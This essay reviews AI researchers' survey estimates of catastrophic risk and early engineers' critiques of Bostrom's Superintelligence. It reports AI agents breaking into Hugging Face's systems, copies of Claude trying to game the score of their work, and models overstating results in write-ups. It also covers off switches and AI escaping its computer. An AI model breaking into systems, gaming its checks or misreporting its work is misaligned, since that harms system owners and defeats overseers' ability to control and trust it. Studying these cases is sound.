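Forecasters have a reputation for always placing human-level AI the same number of years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions an analysis of old predictions that found a gap of roughly 15 to 25 years, though from a small set of data. The conference authors do not fit that pattern well, because the gap between the survey and their predicted date nearly halved, from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

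In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on language technology, the field behind chatbots. 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A person who thought the chance was 5% could reasonably have agreed, so the figure is compatible with the AI Impacts medians. Both results show that the worry was fairly common among researchers before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

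### How the wording changes the answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized headlines that reported the 2023 results as researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The 5% was the median of answers that varied widely. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and many others gave a chance near zero. The question also covered outcomes other than extinction.

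Besides the question about extremely bad outcomes, each respondent received one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that this wording leaves unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and Grace thinks extinction's share may be low.

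In one of the three versions, researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or disempowerment from any future advance in AI, and the median answer was 5%. In another, they considered only cases in which people were unable to control the AI, and the median was 10%. If the answers were consistent probabilities, the second figure could not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way an advance in AI could cause either outcome. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but AI researchers as a group committed the conjunction fallacy, as the American public had over nuclear war.

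Forecast dates are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The median answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task, although an occupation is made up of tasks. Both dates moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the one for occupations by 48 years, so here too the direction of change is a better guide than the dates themselves.

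The scale on which people answer may matter most. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace replies that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt they had to enter a whole number would have entered 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates than those who have not, although more thought should have lowered them. These are good answers to the charge that respondents were rounding, but they do less to show that 5% is a considered estimate, since a percentage scale encourages whole numbers just as the lightning example encourages tiny ones.

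A median can also stay the same while opinion changes. AI Impacts calculated that if the least worried 5% of people had all dropped out before the end of the survey and the next 5% had skipped the question, the true median would be roughly the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. Many respondents must therefore have answered exactly 5%, so a moderate shift in either direction would leave the median there. Changes among people who were already worried would not move it either. If every researcher who said 10% in 2022 had said 50% in 2023, the median would still have been 5%. The three identical medians rule out a large rise or fall in concern, but not a smaller one.

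### Who answers

AI Impacts received replies from 15% of the people it wrote to. If the other 85% all thought there was no danger, the true median would be zero. Critics suspect that people who did not reply were less worried, because a researcher who finds talk of extinction silly has little reason to spend a quarter of an hour answering questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong self-selection can be. It put nearly the same question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, who represented only the kind of people who choose to attend such events. Before the event started, their median answer was in the range from 40% to 60%.

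AI Impacts took several steps to avoid this. Its invitation said that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It paid respondents, typically $50, and sent repeated reminders. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so people did not walk out when extinction came up. In 2022 Grace also varied the names and logos on the invitation, which included Bostrom's institute at Oxford and Yudkowsky's in Berkeley, and saw no systematic effect on the number of replies. (She admits that this was not a careful experiment.)

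The survey also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was again 5%. This stronger evidence is quite a convincing reply to the accusation that worried researchers flooded the survey, because people who barely think about a subject do not campaign about it. It also makes the 5% less impressive as expert opinion, since many of those who gave it were guessing about something they had barely considered.

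People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to answer. Those who did answer expected human-level AI sooner and rated the danger higher, so having fewer of them probably lowers the overall danger figure. Grace knows of a few people who refused on principle. In 2024 she let people say why they had declined. Only 12 of the tens of thousands she had written to gave a reason, and 2 of them mentioned wanting to avoid consequences they expected from the research, such as helping a campaign to slow AI down.

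Later surveys have not settled the matter. University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025, a larger sample, but AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4% and notes that the survey excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, so it is not a neutral judge. It conducted its own fourth survey in 2024, but the FAQ lists the results as "coming soon". The American public's fear of extinction was at its lowest that year, so those results would be the best available test of whether researchers' fear fell at the same time.

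### Hinton, Bengio and others who changed their minds

Until 2023 Geoffrey Hinton thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. That spring he told the *New York Times* that he no longer believed this. One reason was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and share what they learn by combining the changes to their connections, whereas people have to pass on what they know slowly, in words. Hinton had spent much of his career trying to make artificial networks more like the brain, and he came to suspect that they already had a better way of learning. Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be a few years or decades away.

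Both men became alarmed because they had revised their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. The surveyed researchers revised theirs in the same year, but the typical researcher's estimate of the danger did not rise, while Hinton's kept rising. In December 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years, and by September 2026, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he accepted 10% within a decade, a similar probability over a period one-third as long.

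Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, also shifted his position that month. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had worried about the problem for years, so the change was probably in how soon he expected it.

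Individual scientists' changes of mind are a poor guide to the field, because the press is more likely to report an eminent scientist becoming alarmed than one becoming less worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, thinks the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio built the same technology and have seen much the same evidence, yet they disagree about as much as the public does.

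### Asking the same people again

Most of these surveys question different people each time, so a change in the answers may only reflect a change in who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by surveying the same panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers each time. It also surveys superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and members of the public.

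The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. Of the experts and superforecasters surveyed, 264 had also taken part the previous summer. Both times, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is "technology of the century", like electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. These small increases came over nine months in which the business press was often gloomy about AI. The ratings measure only importance, which could be good or bad.

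The median expert on the panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050. To count as AGI, AI had to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost.

In the late spring the institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to insider.gr's Greek edition of a Bloomberg column. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. In September, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That is more than five times the median expert's 2% for a smaller disaster by 2050, a period more than twice as long. Hubinger may be right, but his estimate does not represent the experts as a whole. The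 experts answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

When the institute asked people to assume that AI would progress rapidly, both groups' estimates roughly doubled. The experts have tended to underestimate the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. In the spring of 2026, the experts predicted that by December the best model would manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success on METR's measure. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. By their own reasoning, panelists who underestimate the speed of progress should probably be more worried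 than they are, but only by a factor of about two.

A survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative defined catastrophe broadly, which makes its results look much more alarming. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% without additional safeguards. The definition covers either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks or a stock-market crash blamed on an algorithm would count if it caused losses that large.

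After September's wave of alarm, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Researchers may support a slowdown without having become more afraid. Someone who had believed in a 5% chance of catastrophe since 2016 already had a strong reason to want more caution, and may only recently have come to think a slowdown was possible, now that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for one.

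### Academics, company staff and developers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is based on 111 replies to a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a major machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that paid for the survey. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

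| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
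| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that people exaggerate it, because the two shares add up to 120%. Holding both views is reasonable, and it may be the most common kind of expert unease.

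Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Even fewer knew "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for his 2004 proposal about what a powerful machine should pursue. People who did not know the terms tended to be less worried. For example, 41% of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well. Field concludes that some scepticism about the danger may come from not having read the arguments.

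Field offers only thin evidence that people doubt AI's risks because they don't know the arguments, which would be encouraging for Bostrom and Yudkowsky if true. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Alarm could easily lead to knowledge instead, since people who find a subject alarming read more about it. The handful of safety researchers, who knew the terms and were very worried, must also have strengthened the correlation. Field gave respondents a short text to read, either a well-known warning about AI or an ordinary magazine article, and their opinions hardly changed. A whole book might have more effect than an excerpt, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings should have made some difference.

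Respondents could also have had the idea without knowing the term. Half of them expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is most of what instrumental convergence predicts. People can work in any field without knowing much of its jargon, and 43% of respondents were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a basic idea in machine learning theory.

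Field's industry respondents were the least worried of the three groups, but there were only about 18 of them, and few people in industry work on the most advanced models. The people who do work on those models appear to be more worried. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of the leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. All but two of the 25 were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, an idea the AAAI panel had generally been sceptical of sixteen years earlier.

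The comparison with 2009 somewhat overstates support for the idea. Field and colleagues found many of their subjects by searching for papers on self-improvement, looking through workshops on the same subject and asking for recommendations, and 157 of the 182 people they invited declined or did not reply. Those who took part already thought an intelligence explosion was worth discussing for an hour. They worried most about the concentration of power and rapid progress behind closed doors, more than about extinction.

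Anthropic has published a much larger survey of company opinion, for which it questioned 1,334 of its own employees between 9 and 12 August 2026, a month before Coxon resigned. The polling firm Morning Consult put similar questions to 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten employees expected it to do so by 2027, against 38% of the public.

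Anthropic employees, who can try unreleased models, did not rate today's AI more highly than outsiders do, but they disagreed with outsiders about how fast it will improve. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the same survey, adds that the median employee expected AI to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. That would very nearly meet the condition for an intelligence explosion in Bostrom's equation, which is that the system supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it. Most of the staff also expected American unemployment to pass 12% by then.

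These answers show that Coxon's colleagues expected an upheaval, but not whether they expected it to kill them, because the published questions were about abilities, jobs and growth. Anthropic also tends to hire people who already believe that AI will soon be extraordinary, which is another form of self-selection. The company profits when others share that belief, so its employees may have a motive to exaggerate. However, they were answering an internal poll, and a forecast of mass unemployment is unlikely to make good advertising.

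Academics as a group are calmer than the public about AI in general. Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate scenarios drawn from a list of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts thought the scenarios more likely and saw less risk and more benefit in them. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging how good or bad a scenario was overall. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap in 2026, when 57.5% of its experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

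Software developers' views on the dangers of AI are the hardest to determine, because surveys of them usually cover which tools they use and whether they trust the results. The closest evidence is a YouGov poll of 2,177 Americans from February and March 2026, in which 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of everyone. The tech workers were also a little more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were undecided. More of them expected that a technology would one day become more intelligent than people (54% against 46%). The question about human extinction did not single out AI, so some of them may have had nuclear weapons in mind, and the technology industry includes people who are not programmers, such as phone company salespeople. But if knowing how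 software works greatly reduced or increased the fear, the difference should have been bigger than two points.

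## How engineers answered Bostrom's Superintelligence

Polls seldom record why a programmer is unworried about AI. The AI researchers and programmers who replied in print to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave their reasons, and the earliest replies are now twelve years old, so some of those reasons can be checked against later events.

The book's best-known admirers ran technology companies. In August 2014, a month after it came out in Britain, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In March 2015 Bill Gates told Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, that he would "highly recommend" the book. Sam Altman also praised it that year, and in December he and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI. This does not prove that the book led to OpenAI, but Musk has since said that he helped start the company because he thought Google's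 leaders were too relaxed about the danger. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, repeated Bostrom's remark that his ideas had gained traction at major technology companies, and complained that people kept misdescribing the ideas. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview, Bostrom said he had wanted people to take the risk seriously and to see specific research projects they could take up.

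Many people who built AI for a living disliked Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some thought superintelligence was too far off to worry about. Others thought Bostrom had misunderstood intelligence, or that nobody could test his reasoning. They also had a stake in the debate, because regulation could restrict their work. In a long critique, the AI developer Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation and perhaps for limiting advanced AI to a small set of government-approved researchers.

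### Too far off

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Deep learning, he argued, teaches machines to classify inputs and fit curves to data, which gives them neither goals nor understanding. A malevolent AI would need both, along with hands or tools good enough to outdo people. He thought each of these would be harder to achieve than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of flight. He considered the Roomba perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, and it could not tell a person from a chair. With spectacular luck, he wrote, we might have AI with the intentions of a lizard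 within thirty years.

Brooks was mostly arguing against films in which a computer decides to murder its makers, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require a malicious machine. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) shared Bostrom's concern. It warned that AI could kill everyone as a side effect of doing something else, not that it would wake up one day and want to kill people. It expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but wanted research on making such systems safe to start anyway, because it expected that work to take several decades.

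Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute analyzed 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that experts' dates were no different from amateurs'. Brooks cited this analysis and reasonably concluded that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, but that means his own estimate of "centuries" is also a guess.

Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as how far off the problem is. He argued that if astronomers saw an asteroid that would hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting until the forty-ninth to act. Russell also thought Ng's analogy was wrong, because companies are spending billions trying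 to build human-level AI, while nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. He compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without working out what people would breathe there.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the question of when superintelligence would arrive by polling experts. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that in March 2016 the AAAI wrote to 193 of its fellows on his behalf, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and wrote in MIT Technology Review that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

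*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Dafoe and Russell, pointed out that the poll had not asked whether AI was a threat. Russell was one of the 54. Bostrom, too, had written that the experts he surveyed gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They added that Bostrom's survey had asked about harm, and that more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he stood by his data and said that time would tell about the rest.

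Dafoe and Russell were right about the data, because asking people when superintelligence will arrive doesn't measure how much they fear it. The fellows' forecasts have held up so far. All 80 expected no superintelligence within ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without one. But the forecast of 10 to 25 years, which six of them chose, looks less far-fetched than it did. In the autumn of 2026, AI produced its most striking mathematical results so far, and Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to beat the best humans in mathematics, among other fields.

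Brooks's lizard comparison is harder to judge, since he may not accept that any present system has intentions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026 were pursuing a task, and the company had the same damage to repair whether or not they intended anything. Brooks's point about bodies is better supported. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the AI100 study, a long-running assessment of the field, still listed embodied AI among its open grand challenges. However, the agents did not need bodies to break into Hugging Face.

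The objection that superintelligence was too far off to work on yet has held up worst, because it was an argument about when to start. If Russell and the World Economic Forum article were right that a solution would take decades, the objection delayed the field by some years.

### A single scale of intelligence

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book within months of publication in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). He called its opening chapters the best survey of the subject he had seen but attacked most of the rest. He wrote that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit and that brings power in proportion. Davis objected that nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across animals, and that our ancestors' brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, without bringing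 comparable power. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not proportionally more powerful. He also gave little weight to speed, since a slow machine can do anything a fast one can, given enough time.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He pointed out that Bostrom had called the equations illustrations and the single scale a simplification. He thought speed mattered a great deal, because a scientist who thinks a million times faster than a person would get through about 115 years of thought in an hour and 2,700 years in a day, and would soon be very powerful. But he admitted that thinking faster helps much less when the next discovery requires building something like a particle accelerator.

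As of late 2026, Davis seems to be right about the scale. Brooks had warned of something similar in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), where he called "intelligence" a suitcase word, one into which people pack many different meanings. The abilities described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, are too uneven for a single number to describe. The company's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of the jobs that involved watching over a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that, because abilities are uneven, a system that makes a silly mistake may still have outstanding general intelligence, and one that scores brilliantly on a test may still lack broad ability.

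Bostrom's argument doesn't need the single scale, however. Bensinger quotes a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that starts from programming ability alone. If people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build even better programmers, and other reasoning abilities will probably improve along with the programming. This version requires only that the system be good at making AI and keep improving, whether or not it can fold laundry or understand a joke.

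### Whether intelligence can explode

François Chollet, who created the Keras software that many programmers use to build neural networks, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that AI would not improve itself in a runaway cycle. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

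Chollet's first argument was that general intelligence does not exist, because every mind is specialized for a particular body and environment, as an octopus's mind is for being an octopus. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any regularities, unlike ours.

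Yudkowsky's example was Laplace's rule for predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two-thirds. A rule that always predicts a 73% chance of heads is perfect for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well on that coin, and it does well on every other coin too. One method can therefore be more general than another in any world with patterns in it. Yudkowsky noted that humans are more general than octopuses in practice, since they have walked on the Moon, and he saw no reason why people should be the most general method possible.

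Chollet's second argument was that most of our problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and other people, so a clever person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". For the same reason, he thought an AI with a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a clever person does, just as people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains differ very little from one another, so the range of human achievement is a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself in three days, without studying human games, to play Go better than any human.

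The example is weaker than he made it sound, because Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and science mostly does not. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, sided with Chollet on this point. Barak thought intelligence alone had seldom made individuals influential, and he disliked talk of software as a new species. But he wrote "I am with the alarmists" about the danger of deploying technology whose behaviour people can't predict.

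The third and best argument was about bottlenecks. Chollet accepted that self-improvement is real, but in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* he explains that when you improve one part of a system, another part starts to hold it back. His example is science, where the number of scientists keeps growing and their tools keep improving, yet he thinks progress has been roughly linear. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. He largely agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy, and gave no evidence that an AI would escape the problem. Barak thought that science does accelerate, because it supplies its own tools.

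In Bostrom's ratio, growth depends on how fast difficulty, *R*, rises with intelligence. If *R* rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear, even though the system keeps improving itself. Chollet claims that difficulty rises at least this fast in the real world. Bostrom thought it more likely that difficulty rises slowly enough for growth to take off. Nobody can determine how fast *R* rises by reasoning alone.

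Programmers have another formula for bottlenecks, Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a job cannot go any faster and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, which implies that only about 2% of their work could not be sped up. The median Anthropic employee expects AI to do 95% of model development by the end of 2030. If the remaining 5% stayed at human speed, progress could become at most 20 times faster, even if AI did its share instantly. Bottlenecks of that size would rule out the most extreme scenarios, in which a machine goes from human level to godlike over a weekend, but would still allow 20 years of progress in one year.

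### What AI contributes to AI research

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, restated the sceptical case using the record so far. El Louadi was responding to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and a scenario called *AI 2027*, both of which rely on the chain of reasoning that Good and Bostrom set out. El Louadi wrote that sixty years after Good's essay there were "exactly zero instances" of sustained self-improvement, and that people had conceived every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. El Louadi also argued that progress had followed smooth curves and was getting more expensive. Research spending rose from $52 billion to about $250 billion a year while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6.

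The figures are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody can score above 100% on an exam, so gains must shrink as models approach full marks, however fast they are improving. The smooth curve is weaker still, because El Louadi calculated it instead of plotting measured results. He used an established scaling law to work out what the growth in computing power should have achieved, so the curve could not have shown a bend in actual performance if there had been one. The sixty years are also weak evidence, because Good's argument starts from a machine that is as good as its designers at designing machines, and for nearly all of that time no such machine was close to existing.

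El Louadi's claim about who has the ideas can be checked against later models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the researchers who worked on its pretraining credited people with every central idea, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still attributed all their ideas to people. El Louadi's claim was true for almost a year after he made it and is now mostly true.

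AI's share of the routine work has grown much faster. Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* in May that the vast majority of people he met at the leading laboratories coded entirely through AI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is hardly neutral, but OpenAI's figures are consistent with his account. Its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that people's share of directional decisions was in the single digits, but that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without help, had not yet happened.

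In the most direct test of that last step, AI models were still far from succeeding. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI chose a recent paper that the two models being tested had not seen, in which human researchers described a new training method. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked the two models to invent their own method that would do as well, and let them spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

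Epoch's test was demanding, because it compared the models with a published success, and most human researchers who tried to invent a training method in a few days would fail too. It also covered only one method. But agents failed in another study as well. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, Princeton researchers gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed both of the agents' attempts and rejected them. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after checking them on poor or made-up data. They left more than half of their budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, but that can't explain the unspent money.

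Agents do far better when they can see a score for their work. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a weak model had to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude, working together for another five days at a cost of about $18,000, scored 0.97. But when Anthropic tried the winning method on one of its commercial models, the improvement was too small to tell from noise.

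So AI is supplying more and more of the effort in AI research, the *O* in Bostrom's ratio, while people still mostly choose what to try. Chollet's bottleneck is real and currently looks like judgment, but it may not last. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. None of the published figures measures *R*.

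### Teaching a machine ethics

Davis thought that Bostrom had misjudged which problems were hard. Bostrom wrote that a definition of goodness would ultimately have to be expressed as machine operations, and that this should give programmers pause. Davis replied that the same is true of vision, which Bostrom assumed AI would master. An AI that could manipulate people would have to understand their morals anyway, and if it did, Davis could not see what would stop its makers from getting it to follow those morals. He proposed choosing admirable dead people, whom the machine could not influence, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. It would learn their views from their biographies on the web.

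Bensinger answered that an AI could understand our motives without coming to share them, as we can with a stranger's. People can tell more easily whether a program recognises a cat than whether it is good, and a bad program would have a reason to hide that it was bad.

Davis was right that AI could learn what people consider good without anyone defining goodness in terms of memory addresses. Today's chatbots learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they can readily explain what Gandhi would have objected to. But Davis also expected the step from understanding to obedience to be easy, and on that point Bensinger has been closer to right so far. The nine copies of Claude repeatedly tried to game the test of their work, in an experiment about keeping AI under control. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems came from models that could presumably have explained why breaking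 in is wrong. These are failures of systems that mostly behave well, which is a better outcome than Bostrom's default.

Davis also wanted every machine to have an off switch, connected to its power supply, that it could not reach. That would work for a robot but would be less effective against software that gets out of its own computer. Someone also has to know when to use the switch, and nobody did at first in the Hugging Face break-in. Davis had no objection to rules that would halt AI research well short of human intelligence, which puts him closer to Bostrom's admirers than most of the critics are.

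### Beyond the reach of experiment

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski replied to Bostrom in a talk at a web conference in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He laid out six premises: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, many kinds of mind are possible, computers can become much faster, an artificial mind would run at computer speed, and it would want to improve itself.

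Most of Cegłowski's objections are to the last steps of Bostrom's argument. He argues that superior intelligence does not guarantee control, since Einstein could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and the Australian army lost to the emus in the 1930s despite having machine guns. He adds that a clever machine may not want to conquer anything, citing a brilliant roommate who used his gifts to play *World of Warcraft*. He also doubts that programmers who can't make a secure webcam could give a self-improving machine a stable set of values.

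The last of these supports Bostrom, who also thought that programmers would probably get it wrong. The emus are a bad example as well, because people exterminated the moa, a larger flightless bird, with much simpler weapons. The roommate is a poor comparison because no company would sell a system that behaved like him. Developers keep the systems that work hard at tasks and discard the idle ones.

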